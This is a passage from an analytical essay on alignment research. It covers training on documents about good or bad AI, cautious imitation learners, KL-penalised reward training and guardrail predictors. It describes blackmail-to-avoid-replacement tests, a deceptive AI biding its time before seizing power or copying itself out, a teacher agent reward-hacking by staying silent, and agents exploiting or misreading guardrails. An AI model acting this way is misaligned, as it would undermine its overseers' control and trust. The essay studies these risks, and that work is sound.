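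| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, so the base model hadn't just memorised answers. Documents about misaligned AI, when spread throughout training, raised the rate only from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and made no real difference on the textbook questions.

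Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%, the same as one that chose at random. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, so part of its 45% may come from mishandling the format. That makes the rise to 51% weak evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. The versions given the documents at the end are better evidence, because neither guessing nor always picking the first answer could produce 73.5%.

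Most of the benefit of the aligned documents survived post-training. The model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned answer 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. Post-training slightly increased misalignment in the model trained on aligned documents, perhaps because its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, but the version that received them at the end was worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but acknowledge that they can't explain all of these patterns.

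They also tested OLMo-3, a public model of about the same size that had not trained on their documents. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned answer to 15% of the matched questions. It had been trained more extensively, and the comparison suggests that developers can reach similar scores in other ways.

The results also depended on the kind of text the researchers added. They tried 880 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents about difficult choices. Much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and the other documents resembled the test questions more closely. General personality tests showed little difference between the models. The textbook questions cover many of the same themes as the documents, including deception and the pursuit of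 power. They therefore test the models on new questions about familiar subjects, which is easier than a new kind of situation.

Adding aligned documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the drop. The documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. According to O'Brien, one of the researchers, a newer method that gives the model an innocent explanation for bad examples has had "modestly positive" results.

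### OpenAI's midtraining test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same benefit in a larger model trained to reason. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither. All three then went through reasoning post-training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

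On the two-answer questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but all three scored much better than in the original experiment and the differences between them were smaller. OpenAI reports that such effects tend to disappear after reasoning post-training and do not extend to more realistic tests.

In the seven conversation tests, the two versions with extra documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without them. These tests included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT use and a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The version with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In the agent tests, where models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks they could not do honestly,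 the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

The improvement in conversation may have occurred because both sets of documents made alignment more prominent, whichever choice the AI in them made. The versions may also have become better at recognising tests. OpenAI did not measure this, so higher scores may not mean better behaviour outside the tests.

### Do the results conflict?

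The two experiments share only one test, the two-answer questions, and their results on it agree. Documents about well-behaved AI improved the answers of both OpenAI's model and Tice and colleagues' base models, and documents about misbehaving AI worsened them. The experiments differ in most other respects.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
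| Documents about AI | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | About 340 million tokens |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| When added | Throughout, or near the end of base training | After pretraining |
| Later training | Conversations and preferences, with safety examples | Reasoning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-answer questions, personality tests | Two-answer questions, conversations, agent tasks |

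OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues got their largest effect on base models with only 500 million tokens, so quantity alone probably isn't the explanation, unless larger models need much more. OpenAI's model also started with better scores, which left less room for improvement. The most important difference may be the later training. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which leading developers now rely on, and their models were too small for agent tasks. Their result does not show that the documents would affect an agent's actions, and OpenAI's result is some evidence that they would not.

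Results from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are more encouraging. Its researchers trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by a model carrying out a task. This improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, a long description of the character Anthropic wants it to have, improved alignment more widely, although these texts looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, that explaining the principles could work better, and that doing both worked best.

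In another study on its alignment blog, Anthropic combined documents about a written specification of good behaviour with fine-tuning on examples. The combination reduced agentic misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither method alone reduced it nearly as much. OpenAI's experiment added documents but did not fine-tune on such examples, so perhaps documents need later training that draws on them.

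The type of reinforcement learning may matter too. According to the blog post *Anthropic teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic took versions of a small Claude model that differed in alignment and trained them all further with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned scored better on three measures throughout this training. But the training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. A fair comparison would require training the same model on each set of documents and then applying each kind of reinforcement learning.

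Documents can also change what a model infers from an action. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on tasks became more broadly misaligned. Ordinary alignment training corrected their behaviour in conversation but not in agent tasks. Training on pretraining-style documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character eliminated the broader misalignment. These documents did affect behaviour in agent tasks, perhaps because they addressed a specific mistaken inference.

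Anthropic thinks self-fulfilling misalignment has already happened. In *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company attributes its models' earlier misbehaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Training on stories about good AIs has helped, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the stories could also correct misbehaviour that had another cause.

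### An AI that is biding its time

The main objection to choosing good examples is that an example of good behaviour may not reveal the reason for it. Suppose a story describes an AI that runs a hospital's computers and discovers that it could copy itself to an outside server before engineers change its goals. It reports the security flaw instead. A sincere AI would do this, but so would an AI that wants power and expects a better chance to take it later. If both would act this way with probability 1, no number of such stories will change the odds between them.

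Stories in which an AI does not seize power do provide evidence against a less patient AI. Suppose such an AI takes 1% of its opportunities to seize power. The chance that it takes none of a thousand opportunities is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a thousand independent stories shift the odds towards sincerity by a factor of about 23,000. Designers can extend this evidence by writing about AIs that have had power for decades, no longer face any tests and still do not abuse it.

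How far this helps depends on what the insincere AI is waiting for. Suppose a model initially gives equal weight to a sincere AI and an insincere one. It splits the insincere half equally among AIs that would act within a year, AIs that would act within a century, and AIs that would act only in a situation that no story describes. Stories set a century later, in which the AI still hasn't acted, could rule out the first two groups. The probability of sincerity would then rise from 50% to 75%, and more stories of the same kind would not raise it further.

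A second reply is that authors usually reveal a villain. If 95% of stories about a treacherous AI expose it by the end, each independent story that ends without a betrayal favours sincerity by 20 to 1. This reply is good for ordinary fiction but weaker for documents that developers commissioned to teach good behaviour, since their authors would have left out a betrayal in any case. A capable model might distinguish such documents from ordinary fiction.

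Both replies are about the character that the model learns to write. They do not address deceptive alignment, because an agent hidden inside the network would predict every story correctly, whether the AI in it was good or bad. Adding stories therefore does little to strengthen the earlier arguments that pretraining is unlikely to produce such an agent.

Tice and colleagues suggest a more indirect benefit. A model that begins post-training close to the intended values may be less likely to acquire a wrong goal early and then hide it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains that the starting point could matter because reinforcement learning has a "rich-get-richer" tendency. The more often a model already produces a behaviour, the more chances that behaviour has to earn a reward. This is plausible, but neither the experiment nor the toy model tests whether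 better documents prevent a real model from hiding a goal.

### Widening the range of situations

In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Seth Herd argues that developers should train models on the decisions that would matter most if the models became powerful. In his analogy, a network trained to recognise forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four. It may have trouble with two or six prongs, and more trouble with a wooden fork seen from below. He likens the wooden fork to training a model as a chatbot and hoping that it will behave well in charge of the world.

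Herd suggests two ways to widen the training set. Developers could add new kinds of decision, such as what to do when a user argues convincingly for helping the model escape its developer's control, or when the model infers that it could influence people to run the world better. They could also vary details that should not affect the decision, such as wording and setting. A small share of such examples might be enough, and they would train the model directly on decisions that it would otherwise have to extrapolate from everyday tasks.

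This works well for situations that somebody has foreseen. If a designer suspected that the distribution Q departs from human writing in a particular rare context, they could write about that context, and a single document would be strong evidence against Q. Foreseeing enough of these contexts is much harder, and designers would rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

The experiments give mixed results on how well this training generalises. Tice and colleagues' models generalised to new questions on familiar themes, while OpenAI's showed no consistent benefit in agent tasks. Anthropic's constitution documents and stories helped in situations quite unlike them. Fiction helped Tice and colleagues' models little. They suggest this may be partly because models with 6.9 billion parameters are too small to apply lessons from everyday stories to serious decisions. Researchers could test this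 by training models of several sizes on the same stories.

Some situations are difficult to include in training data. Developers can't train a model on a convincing argument that their whole approach to alignment is mistaken, because if they had one, they would change the approach. A model that reasons better than they do might come up with such an argument after deployment. Developers can train it on weaker arguments and hope that it responds to a sound one in the same way, but no example in the data would show whether it does.

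Herd also says that if most of a model's training rewards seeking power and a small final part teaches it to conclude "I am a helpful assistant", a strong reasoner may decide that the final part was false. Examples about goals are therefore more likely to work if they agree with the rest of the training. He adds that broader data do not directly address the concern that a network might develop an inner agent with its own aims.

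Widening the training set also makes testing harder, because a situation that developers have trained on no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Anthropic found that training on cases close to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Developers would have to set aside whole kinds of situation before writing any training documents, because holding back only individual questions would test an easier kind of generalisation, to new questions on familiar themes.

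## Can a model act safely while uncertain which distribution is right?

Better training data can rule out some unwanted distributions, but others will still fit. Some researchers therefore propose a learner that keeps all the leading candidates instead of trying to find the right one. It acts by itself only where the candidates agree, and otherwise asks a person or does nothing.

### Asking when the models disagree

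Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that gradually takes over a person's job. At each step, it does the following:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh a list of models of the person, counting only the person's own choices as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the leading ones. A model stays in the leading group if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is normally tiny.
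3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose three leading models disagree about what the person would do next.

| | Harmful action | Useful action | Other action | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Second model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
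| Third model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Equal average | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Lowest probability | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A learner that averages the models takes the harmful action more than a quarter of the time, even if the first model is right and the person would never take it. The cautious learner never takes it on its own, but it asks the person for help half the time. It doesn't have to identify the right model, as long as that model is in the group.

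The rule protects against mistakes about the person, but the person can still choose a harmful action. If the second model is right, the person does so in 30% of the cases where the learner asks, so the harmful action happens 15% of the time overall. In general, the lowest probability can't exceed the true one, so the total chance of any given action is at most (1 + chance of asking) times the chance that the person would take it.

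This rule would also handle the distribution Q, which matches human writing except in rare contexts. The learner acts normally where P and Q agree. In one of those rare contexts, their predictions hardly overlap, so the learner asks, and the answer is strong evidence against Q. Designers don't have to guess the context in advance, as they must when they write extra training documents.

### What the theorems guarantee

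The main assumption is that the true model of the person is on the list. The list can be very long. It could include every program that chooses actions within a certain time limit, with each program's weight halving for every additional bit of length. The theorems also cover a world that never restarts, whereas earlier theory had assumed repeated episodes, with a fresh start even after a serious mistake.

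Let w be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues proved five main results:

- The true model stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over an infinite lifetime, the expected total is at most (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) ÷ α³. Questions therefore become rare, although they may never stop.
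- While the true model is in the group, the learner's action probabilities converge on the person's.
- The KL divergence between what happens under the learner and what would have happened under the person grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step falls to zero.
- If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it remains unlikely with the learner in charge.

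The last two results also require that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it.

The researchers tested the learner on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent decides on four features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner considers about half a million models of how the agent decides. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, or about one for every 25 recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

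The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a question at every step of any practical run. Over the 32,768 steps, the limit on unlikely events rules out an event only if its probability under the person is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), so in practice it covers only things the person would never do.

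A realistic model of a person would make the problem worse. Its program would be very long, so its prior weight w would be tiny, and α has to be even smaller. The leading group would therefore include a huge number of models with exceptions. In the earlier calculation, an exception that depends on three particular tokens took about 62 extra bits, far too few to exclude it. The learner would then ask about nearly every three-token sequence that it had not yet seen the person respond to, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences in total.

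Cohen and colleagues suggest that first training on many of the person's choices would raise the true model's weight. They note that this works badly if each rival model agrees with the true one almost everywhere and departs from it at a different moment. Distributions like Q differ from the true model in this way.

### Reward training on top of a predictor

When developers train a base model further with rewards and a penalty for moving away from it, they usually maximise

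average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution for any given prompt:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

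In the example with three actions, suppose the first model is right, so the person never takes the harmful action. Suppose also that β is 1 and a faulty reward gives the harmful action 5, the useful one 1 and the third 0. If the base model matches the person perfectly, the harmful action's probability stays at zero, whatever the reward. If the base model is the equal average, that probability rises from 27% to 96%.

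*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) examines this weakness. Training a predictor makes KL(person ‖ base model) small, but safety depends on KL(new model ‖ person), which can still be large. If a person never takes some action and the base model gives it a probability of 0.01, the first divergence is only 0.01 nats. A new model that copies the base model exactly receives no penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite.

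Their main theorem concerns a predictor that considers every possible program, like the one in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Take any event that has not happened before and any level of reward below the maximum. There is a way of acting after the event that earns more than that level of reward and whose divergence from the predictor, in bits, is at most about

K(reward function) + K(event) + K(target) + d

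K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The target is a number that depends on the chosen level of reward and the history so far, and d is a small constant. The formula has no term for how safely the person behaves.

To prove this, the researchers take each model of the person and build a copy that behaves identically until the event and then pursues reward. If the copy is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data can't change this ratio. The predictor therefore always assigns at least a fraction 2^−Δ of its probability to reward-seeking after the event, and turning that fraction into a certainty takes at most Δ bits.

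These copies are distributions like Q in which the exception is reward-seeking. Whether training would settle on Q matters less here, because the predictor only has to give it some weight. If an exception has a probability of 2⁻⁶², someone sampling from the predictor would see it about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ attempts. An agent allowed a total KL divergence of 43 nats (about 62 bits) from the predictor could follow the exception every time.

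Extra training data help very little. They make simple events less likely to be new, so K(event) rises, but the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after a huge amount of driving. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the agent would then raise the probability only of actions that maximise the faulty reward, even if the base model matched the person perfectly.

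The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the base model, but not that reinforcement learning would find it. The result is worrying only if getting nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour, which the researchers consider plausible for an agent that can take control of its own reward. A neural network may also give such exceptions much less weight than the ideal predictor does.

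### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B, played the student. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, a stricter limit than the usual penalty per token.

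The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget near the start, because after a few silent turns the base model itself predicted more silence.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but silence was at least as frequent. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

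A budget of 10 nats can turn an event that happens once in about 22,000 conversations into a certainty. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly ignore a student. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the base model. Their guess is reasonable but unmeasured, and Mixtral may have learned from web pages that contain long runs of blank lines. The behaviour was also harmless, and silence is simple in itself, not because it maximises reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reward training can amplify simple, unlikely behaviour, but not the claim that this behaviour will be a plan to maximise reward.

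The researchers propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator. The imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, so any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. In the example, the imitator assigns the harmful action a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows it. Always taking the useful action uses ln(1 ÷ 0.4), or 0.92 nats, of the KL budget, compared with 0.22 nats if the base model were the person. This leaves the agent less freedom, and it may sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting.

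### Bounds on harm

An AI could also be cautious about the consequences of its actions instead of about what a person would do. It could then do useful things that no person would think of. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces models of a person with theories of the world. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm, and a program called a guardrail blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high.

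Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and assign an action a 1%, 5% and 60% probability of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is 7.7%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average. A cautious guardrail instead uses the highest estimate from a group of leading theories, chosen the same way as in the cautious imitator. If α is 0.05, the group includes all three theories and the guardrail blocks the action. If α is 0.2, the third theory drops out, the highest remaining estimate is 5%, and the guardrail allows the action.

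The researchers prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is never below the true risk, in any context or at any time. This holds even if the data aren't independent draws. For independent draws, they also prove a simpler bound that multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm and uses the theory with the largest product. That bound holds after enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

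The data collected so far can't distinguish between some rival theories. For example, one theory might predict whether harm occurs, while another predicts whether someone records it. Their predictions match as long as the recording system works. A cautious guardrail can take both theories into account, and if the theory that predicts harm classifies tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

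In a small test with 10,000 episodes per guardrail, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and "died" if a reward exceeded a certain level. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test gives little evidence that caution beats averaging when the agent can act enough to be useful, although averaging may do relatively well in a setting this simple.

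### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", which predicts events but has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument. Two features distinguish its predictor from a language model.

The first feature is how developers prepare the training text. They record most text as a claim made by a particular source, and count only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence as facts. The predictor can then account for why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat without treating the claim as true. In Wagner and Abend's terms, this replaces source estimation with target estimation. The second feature is that training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, so it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.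 Separate code acts on the predictions, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer.

The researchers argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among randomly initialised networks and that training does not favour them. This resembles the counting arguments about scheming, though it reaches the opposite conclusion, and it has a similar weakness. A single rule, such as "report a low risk in any year after 2031", coordinates the answers to millions of questions and may take few bits to specify. If networks are biased towards simple functions, coordinated errors could be much less rare than the number of separate answers suggests.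 The researchers assume that dangerous predictors are rare, and most of the argument's strength depends on that assumption.

The paper specifies what the system for preparing text must achieve, but doesn't give an algorithm for achieving it. It measures danger by what an ideal Bayesian would expect from the available data, which may not include evidence of every hazard. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio leads, presents the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero also acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor.

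This design aims for the Bayesian average rather than the most cautious plausible theory. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a more cautious approach, in which the predictor returns a range of probabilities for harm. The code can then use the top of the range to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer to someone else. With the three theories above, the average of 7.7% would pass a 10% limit, but the range of 1% to 60% would fail because its top is above the limit.

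### Learning the prior

The methods so far leave the choice of prior to the designers or to the network. In the 2020 forum post *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano proposed using people's judgement of which explanations are plausible.

Suppose developers have data on a drug for patients under 60 and want to predict doses for older patients. A network can fit the data and still do anything on the older group. Under Christiano's proposal, developers search for a set of written notes about how the drug works, and they score the notes by

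log(plausibility to a person) + log(probability that a person using the notes gives to the data)

According to one set of notes, kidneys clear the drug more slowly with age. Another set predicts the same doses for patients under 60 but ten times as much for everyone over 60. Both sets fit the data equally well. If a person assigns the first set a prior probability of 0.1 and the second 0.000001, the first is 100,000 times as probable. People then use the first set to predict doses for a random sample of older patients, and the developers train a network to imitate their predictions.

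The network's training questions now come from the same distribution as the questions it will face in use, so it no longer has to extrapolate from younger patients to older ones. People extrapolate instead, using judgement that can be wrong but doesn't depend on the network's inductive bias. For difficult subjects, the notes would be far too long for one person to evaluate, so Christiano expected people to need help from AI systems, which would also have to be trustworthy.

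In a discussion of the proposal, a commenter pointed out that a network could still betray its developers at random. Suppose it gives N answers in training and 10N in use, and each has a 1/(10N) probability of being catastrophic. The chance of no catastrophic answer in training is (1 − 1/(10N))^N, or about 90%, and the chance of at least one in use is about 63%. Sampling the training questions from the right distribution doesn't prevent this, because it works even if the network can't tell training from use.

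Another participant accepted this and replied that the method guarantees only good average behaviour. Developers would need something else, such as a deliberate search for inputs that cause failures, to deal with catastrophes too rare to appear in training. But they have to know what a good answer is before they can search for bad ones, and the notes are meant to provide that knowledge. The cautious imitator handles the random traitor more directly, because it blocks the catastrophic answer if even one leading model gives that answer a probability of zero.

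### Computation and questions

Nobody can run the cautious imitator on a realistic problem, because it would have to weigh an enormous list of programs. A practical version might train several networks and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible alternatives.

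The 100 copies of BERT disagreed widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped, so a group of them would often ask. But they all did badly on passive sentences, where ten copies picked at random would usually agree on the wrong answer and not ask. Disagreement between networks reveals a mistake only if at least one of them doesn't make it, and networks with the same data and design tend to share biases.

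How practical it is for a learner to ask questions depends on the job. A travel agent can answer 487 questions, but a person can't answer one about every unfamiliar phrase in a billion daily conversations. Some questions also need an answer faster than anyone can give one. Waiting for an answer is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which may not be true halfway through surgery.

According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. Developers might then have to train two frontier systems instead of one. The agent can also misunderstand the guardrail. In a case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video, and a guardrail rated its proposed action as having zero risk. The agent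 took the rating as confirmation that it had met all the procedural requirements and went ahead with the action unchanged. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls.

### Can pure imitation reach high capability?

If imitators are safe but much weaker than other systems, developers will probably build the other systems. A critic argued in a forum debate that a model trained only to imitate people can reproduce what they work out in seconds, but not how they come to understand a new subject over months. Developers could add a different method for continued learning, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator. The critic gave the example of a Pac-Man player that first learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then trained for a higher score, it would soon stop being kind.

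A defender replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would also learn. The defender added that better training methods could extend the imitation over longer periods without adding another goal. The critic proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers would stop it at grandmaster level (an Elo rating of 2500) and train a language model on records of its progress. They would then test whether the language model could continue the improvement to a rating of 3500 without further training. The defender agreed that a current model would fail, but expected a future imitator to succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

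The critic has the stronger argument about present methods, and the test would be informative because AlphaZero's later progress is easy to reproduce. But human skill is not obviously a limit for a predictor, as Yudkowsky showed with his example of prime factors. Even at human level, a faithful imitation of a good researcher would be valuable, since developers could run many copies at high speed.

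Caution also limits capability because an agent restricted to steps that a person might take would miss some good solutions. One commenter on the KL paper noted that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best possible.

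### The reward-trained agents of 2026

LawZero describes today's most powerful systems as learning first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that users approve of. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe covers only the first stage.

Bengio and colleagues are also more worried about the first stage, because a model that imitates people may acquire human drives such as self-preservation, and reward training could then strengthen those drives. The two positions are compatible, since an imitator could resist being switched off, as a person might, without wanting to kill everyone. But if Bengio and colleagues are right, even a perfect imitator would be a risky starting point for reward training.

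How much of the imitator's safety survives depends partly on the KL penalty. Suppose the base model would cause some disaster in one conversation out of a trillion. Raising that probability to q costs

q × ln(10¹²) + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) nats

so a budget of 10 nats allows q to reach about 39%. The penalty completely excludes only what the base model gives a probability of zero, and softmax never gives any token exactly zero. Developers also tend to use a fixed penalty per token, not a strict budget. When Cohen and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, a strategy with a high enough reward outweighed it.

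Reward training may never push a model toward such a disaster, and a good reward would discourage it. The calculation shows only that a safe base model and a moderate KL penalty don't rule it out. Arguments about imitators are therefore mainly evidence about what an agent was like before extensive reward training. They are better evidence about an assistant that has had only light post-training on examples of good responses.

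Cautious bounds on harm carry over more easily, because a guardrail checks a proposed action regardless of how the agent chose it. But a capable agent may find the guardrail's mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. If a guardrail wrongly approves one in a thousand harmful actions and the agent can consider 10,000 of them, about ten will pass. An agent that earns more reward from those ten would have a particular reason to choose one, unlike an imitator.
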